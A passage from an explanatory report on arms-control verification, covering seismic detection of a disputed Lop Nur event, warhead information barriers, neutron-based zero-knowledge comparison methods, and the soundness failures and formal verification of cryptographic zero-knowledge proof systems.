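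The location is just as doubtful. Rombach places the event beneath the test site, while Osugi says the CTBTO's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from it. The coordinates of the two events are also about 60 kilometres apart. If they were accurate, the second event could not be the collapse of a cavern that the first had shaken. But the coordinates may be wrong, because they are based on data from only one station.

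The overlap between stations, which protects the network against tampering, had disappeared at this size. By contrast, a larger event near Lop Nur, of magnitude 4.8, was recorded at various distances across central Asia. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

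The archive did let researchers try again with other methods. Kitov found that the data centre's reviewed bulletin listed only one event in the region on 22 June 2020. That event had a magnitude of 3.87 and came 80 minutes after the disputed signal, and it was much too strong to be the same event. A weaker event could be missing because the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4 in that area. The centre's standard detector looks for a sudden rise in energy above background noise and can miss weak signals. Kitov instead compared three days of recordings with the waveforms of 76 known events, since events close together tend to produce similar traces. The comparison produced 30 candidate events, 20 of them between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industry. An analyst still needs to review the candidates, and Kitov does not identify any of them as a nuclear test.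 The search used only data that the stations had sent more than five years earlier.

Other evidence is not much help. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the images, and Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material from the event. The United States may know more, but Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it had further intelligence. The treaty allows states to use information from their own satellites and other national sources, so a government can base its judgement partly on evidence that nobody else can check, however open the signed data are. American research on detecting small tests continues. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives underground for that purpose on 30 September 2026.

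The treaty lets a member state ask another to clarify an ambiguous signal, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. Any member can also request an on-site inspection. Neither measure is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of those with certain nuclear capabilities. By August 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but only 35 of the 44 required ratifications were in place. According to Rombach, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

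Even with the treaty in force, inspectors would have had trouble knowing where to look in this case. The Protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres across in any direction, so no single inspection could have covered both of the CTBTO's estimated locations.

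## Warhead measurements, where the raw data are secret, 1990s to 2025

Measuring a nuclear warhead reveals secret information, so the raw data can't be sent out the way the test-ban network sends out its earthquake recordings. Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or required warheads to be destroyed, would need inspectors to confirm that the object in a container was a real warhead. Otherwise the host country could hand over dummies and keep the weapons.

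All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, and its gamma rays and neutrons could help show whether an object is a warhead. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that such measurements would generally also reveal the amounts and arrangement of the nuclear materials, which all nuclear weapon states treat as highly sensitive. New START, which expired in February 2026, largely avoided this problem. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the treaty's inspectors could only count neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material.

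### From the detector to the green light

Since around 1990, weapons laboratories have tried to solve the problem with information barriers, which keep measurement, analysis and judgement inside sealed equipment and show the inspectors only "pass" or "fail".

Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around an Apple IIe home computer, which makes the steps easy to follow. A gamma ray strikes a sodium iodide crystal and produces a flash of light. A light sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height increases with the energy the ray deposited. A converter turns this height into a number from 0 to 255, and the computer counts how often each number occurs. After 262,144 pulses, which take two to three minutes, the counts form a spectrum characteristic of the object's materials, mass and shape. Welding rods containing thorium surround the crystal and add a peak at a known energy, which the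 program uses to correct the energy scale.

The program then merges the 256 tallies into 12 broad bins and compares them with a template, the 12 numbers it obtained earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. For each bin it squares the difference between the new count *M* and the template count *T*, divides by *T*, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

If the sum is below an agreed threshold, the object passes. A version for real inspections would probably show the result with a few small lights.

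Some information barriers check agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, instead of using a template. This requires no reference warhead, but a host that knows the thresholds also knows exactly which substitutions will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that attributes specific enough to describe a real warhead may be secret.

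### Why both sides had to trust the processor

The host has to establish that the device leaks nothing, whether by design or through a malfunction, a process specialists call certification. Even the duration of a measurement can reveal something about the object, because a more radioactive object reaches the required number of pulses sooner. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest that the device could wait until an agreed time to show its result.

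The inspectors must be sure that no hidden switch turns the light green for a dummy warhead. Specialists call this authentication, which here means checking the equipment as well as the data. Inspectors cannot repeat the analysis on their own computers, as a state can with seismic data, so their confidence in the result depends on every chip and line of code between the detector and the light.

Each side's precautions interfere with the other's. In *Defining the Questions*, a 2010 Los Alamos paper, Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues assume that the host will supply and handle the device, and that no part that has recorded secrets may leave the country or be analyzed by the inspectors. The inspectors therefore cannot take apart the device used for the measurement. Instead, the host could offer several identical copies, from which the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another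 to dismantle at home. But the host might swap a copy after the choice. Hauck and colleagues consulted research on stage magic and warn that inspectors can miss a substitution during a distraction, such as a fire alarm or the arrival of a birthday cake.

Kütt and Glaser found no information barrier that had satisfied both sides in almost thirty years of work on such devices. Glaser and colleagues mention one American device that was certified for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, who had no way to authenticate the device.

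### Shrinking the computer

Designers knew that simplicity would help, but found it hard to simplify their systems. Kütt and Glaser describe an American system from around 2000 that used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine them. Its successor needed only one, which ran a version of Windows XP. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System used a template of just 16 numbers, yet still had two computers. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 and chose a simple 8-bit processor, with published circuit drawings and software. Their first prototype recognised radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for weapons material, and they designed the second to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes.

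Kütt and Glaser's first prototype, from 2015, had few separate parts, but one was a commercial board that ran Linux on a proprietary processor. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) presents the prototype as a cheap platform for experiments, not as a device for inspecting classified items.

The Apple IIe version uses a 6502 processor, a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes. Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist.

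They tested the prototype on a cobalt source and on the same source with a little radioactive caesium added. In 150 measurements of each, the χ² values clearly separated the two. Glaser and colleagues report later tests on a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, in which all 100 repeat measurements passed. These later tests show that the device reliably accepts an unchanged object, but not that it would catch a skilful imitation of a warhead.

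Even with an old design, someone could also hide a new chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's circuit or age, for example with X-ray microscopy. The detector, the power supply and the converter need checking too.

### Testing the whole machine with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering without inspecting every part. They adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to provoke errors. Before handing over the equipment, the inspectors take a series of measurements with secret, randomly chosen settings. When they get the equipment back, they repeat the measurements and compare each spectrum with the original. Radioactive decay is random, so they look for differences larger than chance would produce.

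The test system was a sodium iodide detector connected to a small Linux computer, with a weak caesium source. Vavrek and colleagues then acted as a dishonest host. They left the measurement program unchanged but altered a widely used software library it relied on, so checking the program's hash would not have revealed the change.

In their first attack, the researchers assumed that the host knew the inspection would be between two and three in the afternoon. During that hour, the altered library duplicated 10% of the gamma-ray readings to make up for the 10% of material missing from a warhead. The random settings included the computer's clock, which the researchers set to times between one and four o'clock. The difference exceeded the alarm threshold in 38 of 100 measurements, while an untampered system caused no alarms.

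The second attack added or removed readings to bring the total closer to the expected number. Random changes to the detector's settings altered the total and triggered the attack. Of 100 measurements, 70 exceeded the threshold. The researchers had to double the threshold this time, probably because the detector drifted between series, and the untampered system still caused one false alarm.

The method catches an attack only if the random settings trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code could stay inactive until it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, in which case tests with caesium would never reveal it, so inspectors might need samples of the real materials. The method is also harder to use with an information barrier, which outputs only one to six bits and so leaves little to compare. Finally, the method assumes that inspectors get the equipment back,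 but Hauck and colleagues expect rules that would forbid this once the equipment had recorded secrets.

### Signing only harmless readings

The device can also stay simple if it measures something the host does not mind showing. A host may be willing to reveal that a container stayed shut, even if it will not reveal what is inside. Sandia's Secure Sensor Protocol supports such measurements. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) lists door switches, motion detectors, cameras and a container seal called the Chain of Custody Item Monitor as devices that could use it.

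Each device signs its data and numbers its messages. If message 5,232 follows message 5,230, the verifying party knows that one is missing. The casing destroys the private key if it detects tampering, much as the borehole stations of the 1970s did. The container seal normally reports by radio, which is unwelcome in some treaty inspections. *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report*, by Brotz, Wade and Schwartz, therefore describes two versions without a transmitter.

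These sensors only measure and sign, and the verifying party can analyse their readings however it likes. But if a container held a dummy from the start, its seal would still produce a flawless record. The readings become useful once the parties have some other reason to believe the container holds a warhead, for instance because inspectors saw it come off a deployed missile.

### The Red Box

Some sensors record sensitive information only occasionally. A camera in a weapons plant, for example, may show a closed door for months and then a component on a trolley. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device for such cases called the Red Box. It collects data from a group of sensors, checks that each sensor is genuine, signs the data and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data, removes anything sensitive and forwards the rest to the verifying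 party, which can still check that the data it receives are authentic.

An ordinary signature on a whole file would fail if the host removed even one picture. Signing each picture separately would let the host withhold one without invalidating the signatures on the others. The parties would still need to agree on how much the host may withhold, because a cheating host would want to remove the pictures that showed the cheating.

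With the Red Box, the host decides what to keep secret, so the trusted hardware does not have to. This approach cannot work for a warhead's spectrum, because the sensitive part of the spectrum is also the evidence.

### Measurements that never record the secret

A third approach changes the measurement itself. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), borrows an idea from mathematical zero-knowledge proofs and explains it with marbles. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes their 2014 proposal and gives a slightly simpler version of the marble explanation.

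Suppose the host has two cups of 30 marbles and wants to show that they hold the same number without revealing it. The host secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. If the cups held 30 and 20, the host could try to hide the difference by putting 70 and 80 marbles in the buckets. But the inspector would have an even chance of emptying the cup of 30 into the bucket of 80, and would then count 110 marbles in one bucket and 90 in the other.

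*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014) proposes using neutrons to check whether an object matches a reference warhead. The inspectors believe the reference warhead is genuine, and the host says the object is identical to it. The host first exposes two sets of detectors to neutrons so that each set holds a negative image of the warhead, with high counts where the warhead would let few neutrons through. The inspectors choose which set goes behind which object, and a neutron beam is sent through both objects. If the objects match, every detector ends with the count that a detector starting at zero would have reached with nothing in the beam.

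The proposal used computer simulations of a 19-centimetre ball made of tungsten, plastic and other materials. According to Physics World, the method should reveal whether tungsten had been removed or replaced by lead. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) simulated removing 543 grams, or 7%, of the tungsten. They put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

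Philippe, Goldston and colleagues reported the first experiment in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays until someone compresses the gel, so the detector needs no electronics. They aimed for about 1,200 bubbles in each tube. If the reference object let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles, the host would preload 700.

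The random variation must not reveal the secret either. If the host put in exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 500 would vary, and inspectors could estimate the 500 from the scatter of repeated results. Because the host creates the preload with neutrons too, the total varies just as an ordinary count of 1,200 would.

A pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for a warhead, with seven detectors behind it. The table gives the probability that an object identical to the reference would produce a deviation at least as large as the one observed.

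| Object under the hood | Probability |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed left to right | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

The method easily caught three of the four fakes. The result for the fourth, which had aluminium in place of steel, was less clear, because a genuine object would look that different about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. They used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

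### What a failed test reveals

A panel at Sandia had already examined the proposal. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues liked the inspectors' last-minute choice, which makes it less important to authenticate the equipment. But they pointed out that the method shows only that objects are alike. A set of empty containers would pass unless the inspectors also had a genuine warhead for comparison, and that warhead would have to be kept under continuous custody and present at every inspection.

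Their more serious objection was that mistakes could reveal secrets, because the result is uninformative only when everything matches. If the object stands slightly out of place, its edges appear in the image. If the beam never switches on, the detectors show the host's entire secret preload. Even a demonstration that the equipment rejects fakes would reveal some of it. A mathematical proof can be repeated thousands of times with little effort, but each of these measurements might take hours.

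The host could check the detectors privately before releasing them, but the inspectors might then suspect it had swapped them. Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors before this check and leaving the film undeveloped. If the host finds nothing sensitive, it releases the detectors, and the inspectors compare them with the developed photographs. The film serves as a commitment, like a signed hash of meter readings. Marleau later told R&D World about another method, CONFIDANTE, which makes the comparison in real time and needs no secret preload.

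*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a way to compare warheads without revealing to inspectors what they contain. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, so a neutron beam can identify them. The host puts a foil of undisclosed composition in the beam, and the inspectors see only the combined effect of foil and warhead. They can compare two warheads by measuring both with the same foil.

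In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) combined such a foil with a much simpler device. It has no processor or software, and only 15 of its roughly 500 ordinary electronic parts handle the full signal. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, and the circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed time intervals. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs the neutrons that would arrive in one interval, while the other serves for comparison. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six times the combined uncertainty.

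Inspectors read the two counts from a row of lights and can work out the ratio themselves, so most of the analysis again happens outside the device. But measuring other intervals requires adjusting or rebuilding the circuit. The tests also used thin, flat pieces of uranium, and Kowitt and colleagues leave open how to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the neutron source.

### How much a host can afford to show

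Inspectors can check that a secret template is unchanged without seeing it. Glaser and colleagues propose storing the template's 12 numbers on a punched card, along with 208 padding bits chosen by the host. The device reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspectors record when they first test the template on a trusted warhead. At later inspections, a matching hash shows that the host has not changed the numbers. The padding prevents the inspectors from using the hash to guess them.

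The host can also lay a mask with holes over the card to reveal selected digits. In one example, the visible digits prove that four of the bins each contain fewer than 8,192 counts. If the host later decides to show more, it can cut a new mask without changing the card or its hash.

Glaser and colleagues note that if the whole template were harmless to disclose, an information barrier would be unnecessary. The device could sign its readings, as a seismic station does, and each side could analyse them separately. Sharing raw data works only where the host can safely disclose them, and nuclear weapon states do not believe this is true of a warhead's spectrum.

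## Why a zero-knowledge proof can come from an untrusted prover

In arrangement (b), a host that cannot show its readings uses its own computers to prove something about them. The verifying party can accept the proof even though the host is under suspicion and can program those computers as it likes. This is because of how *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) defined such proofs.

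### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Goldwasser and colleagues compared an ordinary mathematical proof to one written in a book, and their own kind to one explained in class, where listeners can ask questions. In their kind of proof, two programs exchange messages about a statement. The prover sends messages meant to show that the statement is true. The proof checker sends questions that depend on random coin flips, then accepts or rejects.

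The definitions use negligible probabilities. For a statement *n* bits long, a probability is negligible when, for every number *k*, it is smaller than 1/*n*^*k* for all sufficiently large *n*.

Completeness means that for every true statement, the checker accepts the honest prover except with negligible probability.

Soundness means that no prover, whatever its program or computing power, can make the checker accept a false statement with more than negligible probability.

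Zero knowledge protects the prover. For every checker that runs in a reasonable time, including one that asks dishonest questions, there must be a similarly fast program, the simulator, that can imitate the conversation when given only the fact that the statement is true. No fast test can distinguish the simulator's output from what the checker would have seen in the real conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a crime reporter who phones a police officer. If the reporter could have typed out the same conversation at home, he gained nothing by phoning.

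*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version, also requires zero knowledge to hold against a cheating checker that starts with extra information, such as records of earlier conversations. A proof that meets this requirement remains zero-knowledge when repeated, which matters to a host that must prove its compliance every month.

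### A proof with small numbers

The journal version contains a proof about square numbers that is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the host claims that the square of some whole number leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The host has such a number, 10, but keeps it secret.

The host picks a random number, say 15, squares it, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 71. The verifying party then flips a coin. If it shows heads, the host sends 15, and the verifying party checks that 15² leaves 71. If it shows tails, the host multiplies 15 by its secret, 10, and sends the remainder, 73. The verifying party then checks that 73² and 71 × 23 leave the same remainder. Both leave 16.

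Now suppose the host makes the same claim about 6, for which no such number exists. If it again sends 71, it can answer heads. For tails it would need a number whose square leaves 41, the remainder of 71 × 6, and there is none. If it sends 17 instead, it can answer tails with 5, because 17 × 6 leaves 25, but it can't answer heads. No host can answer both, because dividing the tails answer by the heads answer would give a square root of 6, which doesn't exist.

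The host must send its first number before it sees the coin, so its chance of passing a round is at most 1/2. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most one in 1,048,576, and for 40 rounds it is at most about one in 1.1 trillion. A faster computer would not improve these odds, because the missing answer does not exist.

The verifying party learns nothing about the 10. It receives either a random number or a random number multiplied by 10, which is just as random. It could have written the whole record itself, by deciding on tails, choosing 73 and working backwards to 71, so the record would not convince anyone else. An ally or the United Nations could suspect the verifying party of making it up, as they could with the seismic records whose secret key the United States knew.

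The host must not reuse a random number. If it used 15 in two rounds and the coin came up heads once and tails once, the verifying party could divide 73 by 15, working with remainders, and obtain the secret, 10. With a number as small as 77, anyone could also find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

### What the verifying party no longer has to trust

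The definition of soundness covers every prover, including one that runs on a chip with a backdoor, one full of programming errors and one that the host wrote in order to cheat. None of them can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability, so the verifying party doesn't need to inspect the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the verifier "needs not to trust (or to know) the machine" it talks to. It needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin flips.

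The host can therefore generate proofs without adding anything to what the verifying party has to trust. In the example of the 10,000-chip facility, the host could even produce the proof on the chips it is suspected of misusing.

Software engineers rely on the same property. *We Verified the Verifier* (2025), by the software company Nethermind, concerns ZKsync, which processes payments in batches and proves to the Ethereum blockchain that it has processed them correctly. A malicious prover could stop the service but could not forge payments, whereas a faulty checker could let forged payments through. Nethermind judged it infeasible to verify the prover's own code because of its size and the number of programming languages in it. That would be a serious problem for a treaty that required both states to trust such a program.

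The host still relies on its prover for completeness and secrecy. If the prover crashes, the host cannot show that it complied, even if it did. The parties would need a rule for missing proofs, like the rule for gaps in a seismic station's transmissions. Zero knowledge depends entirely on the prover working as designed. A prover supplied by the verifying party might hide readings in the random-looking parts of a proof, as Simmons's seismic station could hide messages in its signatures. But the host can write its own prover and keep it private, since nobody else has to trust it.

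### From conversations to short proofs

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that the method extends from statements about square numbers to any statement that a computer could check quickly if it had the right evidence, assuming that secure encryption exists. "These power readings match the commitments and stay below the limit" is such a statement, with the readings and random numbers as the evidence.

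One way to build a zero-knowledge proof is to translate the statement into a puzzle about colouring a network of points with three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the host shuffles the colours and commits to the colour of every point. The verifying party picks a line, and the host opens the commitments at its two ends, which must differ. If the network has no valid colouring, at least one line will expose the host if picked. With 1,000 lines, it takes about 13,800 rounds to reduce a cheating host's chance of escaping detection to one in a million, and a realistic program would produce far more lines.

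In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to remove the conversation. The host prepares its opening messages for all the rounds, hashes them together with the statement, and uses the bits of the hash as coin flips. The host cannot choose the flips, because any change to the opening messages produces a new hash. The result is a file anyone can check, so the host can also convince an ally or the United Nations.

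A cheating host can now keep trying in private, however, until it gets a hash that suits it. Getting past 40 rounds would take about a trillion attempts, and a Bitcoin-mining chip could do that much hashing in less than a hundredth of a second. With 128 rounds, cheating would be as hopeless as guessing the 128 random bits in a commitment. Soundness therefore no longer holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, only against provers that somebody could build.

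The proof can also be much shorter than the computation and quick for a computer to check. Such a proof is called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). To make one, software first translates the program into a long list of small equations, usually called a circuit. For the meter, one equation might require that the sum of 3,600 readings, plus an unused allowance of zero or more, equals 21,600,000. The prover then encodes all the values as polynomials so that every equation holds only if two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree ten million can agree at no more than ten million points, so if the checker compares them at a random point out of about 10⁷⁶, it will almost certainly detect a difference.

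The first practical systems appeared around 2013. According to the documentation of libsnark, an open-source software library, a theoretical construction from that year led to the Pinocchio system and then to faster successors in 2014 and 2016. *Hash First, Argue Later* (Fiore, Fournet and colleagues, 2016) reports that checking a proof with these systems had become faster than repeating the computation. In the later system PLONK, a proof takes up half a kilobyte, whatever the length of the computation, according to Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*. Producing the proof still took several orders of magnitude more work than running the program, and for AI this remains the main obstacle.

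### What the host proves

The host's statement is "I know data that match the sensor's signed commitments, and the agreed program returns 'compliant' on them." If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the commitments, *H* is the hash function and *f* is the agreed program, the host proves that it knows readings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and random numbers *r*₁ to *r*ₙ such that

*cᵢ* = *H*(*xᵢ*, *rᵢ*) for every *i*, and *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = compliant.

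The verifying party checks the sensor's signatures itself, because the commitments are not secret. *ADSNARK* (Backes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2014) formalised this division between a trusted data source, a prover and a third party that checks the proof, with smart metering as one possible use.

The proof must show that the host knows the readings, not merely that suitable readings exist. If the random numbers are as long as the hash, then for any commitment, about 63% of the false readings have some random number that would make them fit it. Nobody could find that number, so a proof that it exists would be true but useless. Cryptographers therefore require that one could, in principle, extract the data a prover claims to know from any prover that succeeds. In the example with squares, anyone who got both answers from the host for the same opening number could calculate the 10.

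The choice of hash function affects how much computation the host must do. Fiore and colleagues point out that proving the hash can take more work than proving the rest of the program, unless the hash function suits the proof system. They built an alternative that made the prover 1,400 times faster on this part. Since the sensor computes the hashes, engineers have to choose the hash function before they seal the sensor. After that, the same commitments will work for any program, and for any proof system that can handle the hash format.

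A proof cannot show that the committed data accurately describe the world. If the meter is on the wrong cable, the host can give a valid proof about irrelevant readings. *Trust but Verify* (Tsao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for ride-hailing companies, in a scheme without a signing sensor. A company commits to its trip records and then proves that its answers to a city's questions agree with them. Because the company could have left trips out before committing, the scheme also uses roadside measurements and relies on riders to help detect missing trips. It works only if riders and drivers are honest. For an electricity supply, the sealed meter and inspections for hidden cables have to guard against irrelevant or missing readings.

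### Who relies on what

The table sets out what still has to work once the host's prover is no longer a concern for the verifying party.

| Component | What the verifying party needs from it | What the host needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and its key | Accurate readings that nobody else can sign | No inflated readings, hidden messages or predictable random numbers |
| Hash and signature schemes | The host cannot swap readings or forge signatures | Nobody can recover readings from commitments or forge evidence |
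| Agreed program | It returns "compliant" only if the host kept the rule | It accepts lawful conduct, and its answers reveal no more than agreed |
| Proof checker | It rejects false proofs | Little, since the host can run its own copy |
| Setup, if the system needs one | Nobody kept the secret values behind it | Little, in systems that stay secret under a hostile setup |
| Challenge randomness | The host cannot predict or steer it | Nothing, since secrecy holds against dishonest questions |
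| Prover and the host's computers | Nothing | The proof appears on time and leaks nothing |

Both sides need to review the agreed program, because zero knowledge does not hide what the answer itself reveals. If the verifying party could choose a new threshold each time, 14 yes-or-no answers could identify one reading among 10,000. Tsao and colleagues make the same point about traffic data and want the parties to agree beforehand on which questions are acceptable.

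Many SNARKs need a setup in which someone computes public parameters from secret random values and then destroys those values. Anyone who keeps the values can forge proofs. *The infinite inflation glitch*, an account of a flaw in one such system, explains that the usual precaution is a ceremony in which many people each contribute some of the randomness. If at least one participant is honest, nobody learns the secret values. Two rival states could each take part and trust only their own contribution, much as each party in Simmons's chain of signing devices trusts only the device it built.

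The setup poses less risk to the host. Fuchsbauer showed, under a plausible mathematical assumption, that the most efficient SNARKs of the time either kept the prover's data secret even if someone chose the parameters maliciously, or could be made to with small additions. With such a SNARK, the verifying party could run the setup alone, but it could then forge proofs, so the proofs would not persuade outsiders. Some newer proof systems need no secret setup.

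### Where proof systems have failed

All this assumes that the proof system is sound, and some have not been. The best-known case is Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, so anyone who can forge a proof can create money. Its setup ceremony in October 2016 was careful. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) reports that six people computed the parameters in parts, using new computers that they had stripped of wireless and network chips and later destroyed.

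The error was in the published mathematics. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reports that the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon noticed it on 1 March 2018. The public parameters included extra values that should have stayed secret. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, explains that these values let a prover with one valid proof make proofs of other statements. Zcash changed to another system with a new ceremony in October 2018 and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. Gabizon also proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, the old design is secure with the extra values removed.

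Parno (2015) had already found a different error in this design, reported in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*. The repair affected performance, so the speeds published in six papers were inaccurate to some degree.

In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a group of bugs called "Frozen Heart" in several programs that used Fiat and Shamir's method. The programmers had left some public values out of the hash that replaces the coin flips, so a cheating prover could adjust those values after seeing the challenge. The fix was to include all the public values in the hash.

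In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov raised doubts about the method by showing that one family of proof systems, some of them in practical use, becomes unsound when a hash replaces the coin flips, whichever hash function the designers choose. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) describes the vulnerable situations as "still highly contrived" but the result as important, because it rules out a general proof that the method is secure. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the attack to variants of two other systems. In these attacks, the attacker has to control the code of the program whose result it is proving. Fenzi also gives a provable remedy, which is to compute the first challenge from the equations the program produces instead of the program's text.

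A host and a verifying party that have both inspected a fixed program are less exposed to such attacks than a public service that accepts programs from strangers. Because the two parties know each other and stay in contact, they can also avoid the problem by having the verifying party send its own random challenges, as in the original proofs of 1985. The verifying party then can't use the record to convince outsiders.

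The most worrying recent failure was in a circuit, the part that corresponds to the agreed program. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found that the equations behind Orchard, a newer part of Zcash, did not fully constrain one multiplication. A prover could feed false values into it and still pass the check. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had been there since May 2022 and was fixed within days of its discovery. They think it unlikely that anyone exploited it, but cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone did, because Orchard hides the payments. Axiom, a company that develops another proof system, warns that human auditors easily miss omitted equations and that ordinary software tests cannot detect them.

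Criminals have begun to exploit such errors, though so far on a small scale. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* describes the first known malicious attack on a live zero-knowledge system, in February 2026. Veil, a private payment service, had skipped the second phase of its setup, which let anyone who noticed forge proofs. It lost about $5,000. A few days later, the same mistake was found in a much larger lottery application.

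Errors can also harm the host. Sefranek found that the original specification of PLONK did not properly guarantee zero knowledge, although several real applications used it. The designers corrected the specification in 2022.

These cases give a verifying party good reason to distrust any single proof system, particularly a new one. They are a weaker argument against signing sensors, because a sensor's commitments remain usable when a proof system fails. The parties can install a corrected checker, and the host can prove its old statements again from the readings and random numbers it has kept. Zcash could not realistically ask everyone who had ever made a payment to do this. A treaty would have to require the host to keep this data, since otherwise the host could claim to have deleted it.

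The verifying party could also require proofs from two unrelated proof systems for the same commitments. A cheating host would then have to break both, though an error in the agreed program itself would still go undetected.

### Proof checkers that a computer has verified

Another response is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. ZKProof's *What’s “Verified Verifiers”?* says the zero-knowledge verifier is a good place to start because it is fairly small and self-contained, and has to withstand every kind of prover.

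Nethermind took about two and a half months to complete the first such proof for a checker in live use, ZKsync's. The proof shows that the code behaves exactly as an abstract model of the checker specifies, but Nethermind left proving that the model is sound for later.

A verified soundness proof can be wrong. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examined software for another zero-knowledge protocol whose developers had claimed machine-checked guarantees of all three properties. The paper described an attack that made honest checkers accept false statements, and showed that a checker could recover the prover's secret data. The computer had checked the proofs, but the definitions and models behind them were flawed.

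Much of the work in 2026 uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *ArkLib* describes a growing Lean library of specifications and security proofs for SNARKs. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated production cryptographic code into Lean and had AI systems find the correctness proofs. Lean's small core program checks every proof, so an AI mistake cannot make a false theorem pass.

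People still have to check that the theorem is the right one. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues present a proof system (unrelated to the payment service) whose security properties AI models largely verified in Lean. They caution that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper or any working program, and they leave that comparison to human auditors.

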